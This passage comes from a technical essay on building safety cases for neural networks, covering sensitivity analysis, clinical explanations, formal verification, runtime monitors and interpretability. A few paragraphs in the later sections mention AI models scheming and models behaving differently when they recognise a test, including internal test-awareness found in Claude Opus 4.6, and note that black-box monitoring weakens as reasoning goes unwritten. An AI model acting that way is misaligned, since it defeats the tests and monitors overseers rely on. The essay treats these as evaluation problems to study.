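**Robustness.** A program searched for changes to one patient's record that would switch the prediction from "continue ventilation" to "ready". It produced three examples, each changing at least five items, and Jia and colleagues took this as a sign of robustness for that patient.

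The evidence for clinical association makes some gross errors less likely, such as heavy reliance on ethnicity, but it is limited. The reference patient had the lowest recorded value of every input at once, which no real patient has. The scores are also averages over the whole dataset, so a score near zero does not rule out an effect on some patients. A more direct black-box test would change only the recorded ethnicity for many patients and check whether the predictions change. Agreement or disagreement with doctors' expectations is not conclusive either, since Baxt's heart-attack network was accurate for reasons that often made little clinical sense.

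The evidence for robustness is weaker. All three examples share three changes: a lower pressure setting, a different ventilator mode, and a successful breathing trial where the record had no result. The breathing trial alone might have changed the prediction. The program found examples with five changes, but fewer might be enough. Testing every smaller combination of the first example's five changes would take only 30 queries. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that one patient is not enough, and they mark the robustness goal as unfinished.

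Jia and colleagues concluded in 2022 that explanations have a valuable role in a safety case but cannot assure safety by themselves. They reached this conclusion by a different route from Kurd and Kelly, whose problem in 2003 was to show that a network matched its target function. In the hospital, nobody could fully specify the target, so Jia and colleagues used explanations to let clinicians judge whether the basis for the network's outputs looked sensible. They see no role for explanations in checking that the software is correctly built and gives repeatable results, which still needs ordinary software engineering. They expect that a real deployment would often need clinical trials as well.

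### Core evidence that only corroborates

A more recent proposal, *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025), gives explanations a larger role. It notes that the two clinical-safety standards for English health software, DCB0129 and DCB0160, require a hazard log and a safety case but do not define what evidence of interpretability either should contain. It adds explanations at five stages, from identifying hazards to monitoring after release, without creating new documents.

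Gigiu calls explanations "core safety evidence" and "corroborative rather than conclusive". Both descriptions can hold, because evidence is core if every safety case has to include it and corroborative if no claim may rest on it alone. For example, a hospital could require an importance ranking for every network it buys and still refuse to approve a network based on its ranking alone.

The proposal's worked example makes it harder to keep to the second part. In a simulated warning system for sepsis, a SHAP analysis showed that the model gave too much weight to age and white blood cell count, and too little to lactate and breathing rate. The simulated team logged the hazard that the system might miss patients with unusual symptoms. After the model was retrained on additional data, new explanations looked better balanced, and the team filed them as validation evidence.

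It makes sense to raise the hazard when a ranking looks odd, because checking the ranking takes little effort and an odd one justifies a closer look. But an improved ranking is not a good reason to clear the hazard, which was missed patients. The direct check is to count how many unusual cases the retrained network misses. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that one cannot reliably tell from SHAP scores alone how an output responds to an input, so better-looking scores are poor evidence that the misses have stopped. Gigiu says that explanations should complement performance testing, and a real safety case would have to report the count of missed cases alongside the scores.

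In their guidance, regulators mostly ask for transparency without settling how much a given explanation proves. Gigiu cites Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to give deployers adequate information, and the Good Machine Learning Practice principles for medical devices, which call for clear information for users. A developer could use a sensitivity table to help meet either demand, but meeting it would show that the developer had informed the user, not that the network is safe.

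Older industrial guidance was stricter. Kurd, Kelly and Austin reported in 2007 that the international standard IEC 61508 allowed neural networks in safety-related systems only at its lowest safety level.

### Frontier models and outside auditors

Safety cases have since spread to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Lee and colleagues sort the evidence in such cases into seven overlapping families, including empirical, mechanistic and formal evidence. Sensitivity results would count as empirical. Lee and colleagues also point out that companies often build on a model that somebody else maintains and may update without notice. After such an update, an existing sensitivity table describes a model that is no longer in use. Jia and colleagues made a similar point about explanations in general, saying that developers should produce new ones after every update.

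Feakins and colleagues, who also work at York, think too many of the safety cases AI researchers have proposed so far rely on the argument that a model is safe to release because nobody found a problem in tests just before release. An aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one step in the argument. Feakins and colleagues also object to a published template in which the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument to connect them. A safety case that attached a table of sensitivities directly to G2 would also lack this connecting argument.

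Feakins and colleagues' remedy is evidence from the whole life of the system, including the choice of training data and the later training meant to make the model refuse harmful requests. This would strengthen most safety cases, but developers would still need black-box tests to find out whether such measures worked. One of their examples is a training method that reduced scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developers did not intend, from over 10% to under 1%. Those rates were measured by observing models in tests, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

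Stephen Casper and colleagues applied a similar criticism to outside audits in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Auditors of leading models had mostly been limited to querying them. Casper and colleagues argue that with access to the weights, auditors could mount stronger attacks, study the model's internal activity, and train it further to see what it can be made to do. They also want auditors to see "outside-the-box" information such as training data, documentation and internal test results, which is close to what Feakins and colleagues want in a safety case.

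Their aim differs slightly from Kurd and Kelly's. An auditor with access to the weights is more likely to find any failure that exists. But G2 requires a reason to believe that there are no failures, and even a stronger search that finds none doesn't meet that requirement.

A developer might reply that weights are valuable and could leak. Casper and colleagues propose secure facilities, controlled interfaces and legal agreements, which reduce the risk at some cost. A better objection is that a black-box audit is sometimes enough. One harmful output refutes the claim that a model never produces any, whether or not the auditor can explain it.

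Although people can read little from a model's weights, the steering tests of Cyberey and colleagues suggest that auditors could make modest use of them. In the credit task, the tests pointed to a gender bias that further queries confirmed. In the simulated trials, however, they conflicted with the black-box tests, and access to the weights did not settle which result to believe.

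## What to add to sensitivity results

The heater network shows what an assessor needs besides sensitivity results. Its output must never exceed 1.2 but reaches 1.8 on the bump, and an ordinary sensitivity analysis would probably miss the bump. Other kinds of evidence can reveal the hazard, rule it out or make it harmless.

### Proving a bound from the weights

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated range. Thrun's validity interval analysis was an early form of it. A network with two ReLU units is enough to show how current tools work. Suppose it measures the gap between the two valve readings:

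$$h_1=\text{relu}(x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\text{relu}(x_2-x_1),\quad y=h_1+h_2$$

One unit outputs the gap and the other outputs 0, so $y$ can't exceed 1. A tool that has to prove $y\le 1.2$ doesn't start with that insight. It passes the whole range of inputs through the network:

1. Both readings lie between 0 and 1.
2. The difference $x_1-x_2$ is at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 1 − 0 = 1. The same limits apply to $x_2-x_1$.
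3. A ReLU unit replaces negative sums with 0, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ each lie between 0 and 1.
4. Adding the two intervals puts $y$ between 0 and 2.

The range is correct but too wide to prove the claim, because it allows for both units outputting 1 at once, which can't happen. The tool therefore splits the problem into two cases. If $x_1\ge x_2$, the second unit is off and $y=x_1-x_2$. If $x_1<x_2$, the first unit is off and $y=x_2-x_1$. In both cases $y$ is at most 1, and together they cover every input, so the claim is true. Cutting each reading's range in half and repeating the four steps on the four resulting squares would also prove it.

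Every unit can be on or off, so a network with 300 units has up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2\times10^{90}$. Better bounds reduce the need to split. When $z$ lies between −1 and 1, $\text{relu}(z)$ is never above the straight line $(z+1)/2$. Using this line for both units gives

$$y\le\frac{x_1-x_2+1}{2}+\frac{x_2-x_1+1}{2}=1$$

The readings cancel, and the proof needs no cases. Engineers call this "linear bound propagation", and they call systematic splitting into cases "branch and bound".

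Even plain intervals with splitting work well on the heater network. The first pass bounds the output between 0 and 2. The tool then cuts the range of $x_1$ at 0.5. In the lower half, $x_1$ is too far from 0.8 for the bump to appear, so the output is at most 0.5. Cutting each of the other four ranges at 0.5 rules out the bump in half of the remaining space, so five cuts prove 31/32 of the input space safe. If the tool keeps cutting the box with the highest bound and queries the centre of each new box, it finds an output of 1.58 after at most 25 cuts. Random querying needed 14.3 million queries for a 95% chance of finding any hazardous output. The heater is an easy case, however, because each part of its bump depends on a single reading, which keeps the intervals tight.

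### What the tools can prove today

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on standard problems. For each problem, a tool had to prove a property or produce a counterexample within a time limit. Tools gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The best tools combined linear bound propagation with branch and bound and ran on graphics processors.

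| Networks | What the tools had to check | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), 5 inputs and 300 units | Ten properties of the turning advice, over stated flight conditions | All 186 problems, by three tools |
| Safety certificates for control systems, 2 to 6 inputs | Two properties over the whole bounded range of states | All 12, by three tools |
| VGG-16, an image network with 138 million parameters | Small changes to one or more pixels don't change the label | All 18, by one tool |
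| Image networks trained to be easier to verify | The same, on problems that included many hard ones | 38 of 60 |

Each collision-avoidance problem had a time limit of 116 seconds. When researchers first attempted these problems, some took days and others never finished. Verifying a controller with five inputs, like the heater's, is therefore well within current capabilities. The VGG-16 result shows that verifying a large network can also be feasible, but those proofs cover only small changes to particular images. Nobody can define mathematically what every picture of a cat looks like, so verifying an image network usually means proving that its answer is stable, which is a much weaker property than being correct.

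Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools received penalties in the main track for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. An early prototype received 955 penalties, fourth-placed NeuralSAT received 94, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, received one. On a set of 200 vision transformer problems, a tool called ACT reported a proof for every problem, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT's answers may well be right, but its score can't confirm this, because the set's designers had removed nearly all the problems with counterexamples and a tool that always answered "proved" would also have scored 100%.

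An assessor should therefore ask for a second tool's answer and for a margin between the proven bound and the limit. Verifiers often treat numbers as exact while computers round them, so it's safer to prove that the heater's output stays below 1.19 than to prove only that it stays below 1.2. Ladner and colleagues say that a long-term goal for the competition is proofs that a separate program can check.

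### Sensitivity from guaranteed ranges

The same interval calculations can produce a sensitivity measure. Ochnio and de Angelis (2025), in *Subinterval Sensitivity for High Dimensional Models*, cut one input's range into pieces, leave every other input at its full range, and calculate a guaranteed output range for each piece. With $N$ equal pieces, their index for input $i$ is

$$S_i=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{w(Y_{i,n})}{w(Y)}$$

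where $w$ is the width of a range, $Y$ is the output range over all inputs, and $Y_{i,n}$ is the output range when input $i$ stays within piece $n$. If confining an input to a small piece makes the output much more certain, the index is high.

When each of the heater's readings is split into ten pieces, the full output range has a width of 2. In the two pieces where $x_2$ lies between 0.1 and 0.3, the bump can appear and the width is still 2. In the other eight, the bump can't appear and the width is 1. The index for $x_2$ is 1 − 12/20 = 0.40, and $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ get the same score. The first reading scores 0.85. An analyst using Sobol indices would have discarded the other four readings.

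The ranges used to compute the index are even more useful than the index itself. They prove that the output can exceed 1 only when all five readings lie in the pieces next to the bump, a region that makes up $0.2^5$, or 0.032%, of the input space. The 50 interval calculations therefore narrow the search to this region, where about 4,600 random queries have a 95% chance of finding at least one hazardous output.

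Ochnio and de Angelis tested the method on a network's parameters instead of its data inputs. The network had five ReLU units and 16 weights and biases, and they let each one vary by 1 in either direction. The interval and Sobol indices identified broadly the same parameters as most important, but the interval indices took half the time to calculate. When the researchers added a unit that never switched on, its three parameters correctly scored zero. They also tried a black-box version, which estimates each output range from up to 800 samples. It gave substantial scores to parameters with no effect, and they advise against using it with more than five inputs.

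The paper's claims for the method go a little too far. An input can affect the output even when its index is zero, contrary to what the paper states. Suppose an alarm sounds when exactly one of two switches is on. Fixing either switch still leaves both outputs possible, so both indices are zero although both switches matter. The paper also argues that interval arithmetic suits trained networks because no weight appears twice in the calculation. That is true of its network with one hidden layer, but in deeper networks an early weight affects the output through several paths. Data inputs do so even in small networks, which is why the first bound on the two-unit network was too wide.

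### Limits and monitors during operation

A developer can also accept that the network may be wrong and stop the error from reaching the heater. A limiter that caps the command at 1.2, as in the example for Kurd and Kelly's goal G5, works for a network of any size and is simple enough to test thoroughly. But the capped command is still wrong, so the limiter should record every time it acts.

In the heater, a monitor on the inputs needs only five range checks to tell whether the readings have entered the small region where the proof doesn't hold. It can then switch to a simple controller until they leave. If readings were spread evenly and arrived ten times a second, it would switch about once every five minutes. If the heater normally worked near the bump, the simple controller would be in control most of the time.

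Zhao and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for classifiers, in which a simpler, formally verifiable classifier takes over when the main one reports low confidence. This protects against errors that come with low confidence. The heater network's output includes no sign of low confidence, since it returns 1.8 in the same way as 0.8.

Adding a second full system helps less than you would expect from multiplying the two failure rates. Suppose two systems each fail on one demand in 1,000, and an accident requires both to fail. If their failures were independent, both would fail once in a million demands. But both tend to fail on difficult demands. If the second fails on a tenth of the demands where the first fails, both fail once in 10,000. A monitor that uses the same sensors as the network has the same weakness, because one faulty sensor can give both wrong data.

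### Records from operation

Zhao and colleagues' reliability argument starts with some confidence from development and adds the record of operation. Suppose an assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the probability of failure per input is at most $\varepsilon$, and wants to know how confident to be, after $n$ independent inputs without a failure, that it's no more than a larger figure $p$. The least favourable belief that fits the starting point puts $\theta$ at exactly $\varepsilon$ and everything else just above $p$. Bayes' rule then gives

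$$\text{confidence}=\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Suppose a verifier has proved that a corrected heater network never exceeds 1.2, and the assessor is 90% confident that the proof is sound. Then $\theta=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0$. After 300,000 inputs without a failure, the assessor's confidence that $p$ is at most one in 100,000 rises to 99.4%.

The result depends heavily on the assessor's initial confidence. If the assessor had begun with 90% confidence in the target itself, one failure in 100,000 inputs, then $\varepsilon$ would equal $p$, the formula would return 90%, and no length of failure-free operation would raise it. The target is also modest, since a controller that just met it while processing ten inputs a second would fail about every three hours.

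The calculation assumes that the network and its conditions of use stay the same. Zhao and colleagues point to extensions that drop these assumptions, including one for systems whose failure probability changes after an update and one that treats changing conditions cautiously.

### Networks that people can read

Instead of analysing an arbitrary network, a developer can build one whose function is visible from the start. Kurd's own design, which he developed with Kelly and Austin, is a hybrid of a neural network and a set of fuzzy rules. Each unit represents a rule such as "if the first reading is high, the output is 1". A reading can be partly high, so each rule applies to some degree $\alpha_j$ between 0 and 1. If rule $j$ recommends the output $a_j$, the network's output is the weighted average

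$$y=\frac{\sum_j\alpha_j a_j}{\sum_j\alpha_j}$$

Two rules are enough for the heater. The first gives an output of 1 when $x_1$ is high and applies to degree $x_1$. The second gives an output of 0 when $x_1$ is low and applies to degree $1-x_1$. The average of their outputs, weighted by these degrees, is exactly $x_1$, with no bump.

A weighted average can't exceed the largest value in it. If the developer keeps every $a_j$ at or below 1.2 during training, the output can't exceed 1.2 for any readings, provided that at least one rule applies. This guarantee still holds after further learning, unlike an ordinary proof. However, the guarantee doesn't show that the rules are right. The number of rules can also grow quickly, since covering every combination of low, medium and high takes 243 rules for five inputs and about 3.5 billion for 20.

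Two-level lattice networks, which also appeared in the 2026 competition, offer another compromise. They group linear functions, take the smallest value in each group, and output the largest of these. If every group contains a function that stays below 1.2 over the whole input range, the output does too. Checking a linear function is easy because its highest value is always at a corner of the range. Five of the general-purpose tools solved all 32 lattice problems, which had two inputs each.

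For images, developers more often keep an ordinary network and train it to be easier to verify, which makes it less accurate. One network in the competition labelled 83.5% of a set of small photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the whole set, the label was right and a verifier could prove that it stayed right when every pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the two figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

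### Looking inside large models

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal mechanisms that produce a network's behaviour. It would work very well on the heater network. Someone inspecting the weights would find a unit that adds five signals and subtracts 4, so it switches on only when all five are strong. Each signal is strong only when one reading is close to a particular value. This describes the bump and gives its position without any queries to the network.

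Large language models are much harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 researchers could extract recognisable features from models with billions of parameters using sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's internal activity as a small number of active components. Their survey also lists problems with these tools, including features that change when researchers retrain the tools from a different random starting point.

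Barez and colleagues also warn that finding information inside a network doesn't show what the network does with it. For example, the heater's first layer contains the exact value of $x_2$ for every input, so a tool that reads internal activity would always find it there. But $x_2$ affects the output for fewer than three inputs in a million.

In the survey, Barez and colleagues are cautious about whether understanding models makes them safer. They argue that behavioural tests can miss sophisticated failures such as deception, which is a good reason to look inside models. But they also write that it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for those failures, and they count false confidence from partial understanding among the risks. This supports using mechanistic evidence alongside tests, but not claiming that a model has no dangerous mechanism.

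*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one copy of a language model to turn internal activity into text and another to reconstruct the activity from that text. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used this tool to find cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it recognized it was being tested, although its output never mentioned a test. This matters to an assessor because it affects how far the results of black-box tests apply to ordinary use. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true explanations, so each explanation needs further investigation. The researchers checked their audit findings with independent methods.

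In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus from mainly seeking a full understanding of how models work to research that could help safety within about 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). One reason is a worry that black-box monitoring will get worse, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Tools that translate internal activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but Lindsey does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shift by a Google DeepMind team, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly.

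Mechanistic evidence on large models therefore plays a supporting role in a safety case. It can justify a new test or raise an alarm, but the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the model is safe.

### Useful jobs for sensitivity analysis

Sensitivity analysis is much better at showing that an output depends on an input than at ruling this out, so its best uses rely on positive findings. If the output changes in even one query where only $x_2$ changes, it certainly depends on $x_2$, but if it stays the same in a thousand such queries, it may still depend on $x_2$ at inputs that weren't tested.

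An analyst can use sensitivity analysis to find suspect inputs. If changing a patient's recorded ethnicity alters a prediction, or changing the reading from a supposedly disconnected sensor alters a command, the developer has a specific effect to explain. These checks are quick and need no access to the weights.

Sensitivity results can also guide testing and verification. Testers can use steep changes to find where a small sensor error could matter, and large interactions to find which inputs they need to vary together. The verifier CORA, which came sixth in the 2026 competition, builds partly on a method by two of its developers that uses sensitivity analysis to decide where to refine its bounds.

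Experts can compare the results with what they expect. They should write down the expected direction of each effect before they see the results, because it's easy to invent a reason for almost any ranking afterwards. They should investigate any surprises, but they shouldn't close a hazard just because the results match their expectations.

After retraining, the developer can submit the same queries to the old and new networks. It's best to compare the outputs, since two networks can have the same sensitivity indices and different outputs. Any difference proves that the function has changed. If there is none, the networks could still differ on other inputs, but for a small network a verifier may be able to cover those too. The competition's new format allows a property to refer to several networks, so a developer can ask for a proof that the two networks' outputs never differ by more than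 0.01.

### A safety case for the heater

Suppose the hazard is overheating and the top claim is that the heater never receives a command above 1.2. A fragment of the safety case might look like this:

1. **For all readings between 0 and 1, the network's output stays below 1.19.** Two independent verifiers prove it from the weights.
2. **Readings outside that range never reach the network.** An input check replaces the network's command with a safe one, and tests cover each sensor's failure modes.
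3. **The network in service is the one that the verifiers checked.** The controller compares the file with a stored fingerprint every time it starts.
4. **If any of these claims is false, the command still can't exceed 1.2.** A separate limiter caps it, and engineers have analysed and tested the limiter.

The original heater network fails at claim 1 because the verifier finds a set of readings that produces an output of 1.58. The developer has to retrain the network and rerun the whole proof. Adding the counterexample to the training data and checking that it now gives a safe output would not be enough, since retraining might only have moved the bump to other readings.

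Claim 4 alone could support the top claim. The first three are included because the limiter may fail, and because a network that regularly relies on it is not working properly. The next table shows why no single item would be enough for the heater as a whole.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Hazard that would survive it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity results | The output responded to these readings at these queries | The bump |
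| 3 million random trials without a failure | Fewer than about one input in a million is hazardous, with 95% confidence | The bump, which could appear often if the heater works near it |
| Interval-based sensitivity | Outside 0.032% of the input space, the output is at most 1 | The bump, inside the remaining region |
| Formal proof | The network's output never exceeds the limit for readings in range | A sensor stuck at a believable but wrong value |
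| Input check | The network never acts on readings out of range | The same stuck sensor |
| Output limiter | The heater never receives a command above 1.2 | A command of 1.1 when the right one is 0.2 |
| Operating record | Failures are rare under present conditions | A failure that appears only under new conditions |
| Readable rules with capped outputs | No combination of rules can exceed the limit | A wrong rule whose output is within the limit |
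| Mechanistic analysis | Known parts of the network work as described | A mechanism that the analyst missed |

Several rows don't rule out a command that is below 1.2 but still wrong. If that could cause harm, the safety case needs another claim, for example that the output is always within 0.1 of $x_1$. A verifier can check this too, because the engineer can write down what the heater should do. Nobody can write such a specification for the intensive-care network that Jia and colleagues studied, so the evidence that its predictions are correct has to come from patients.
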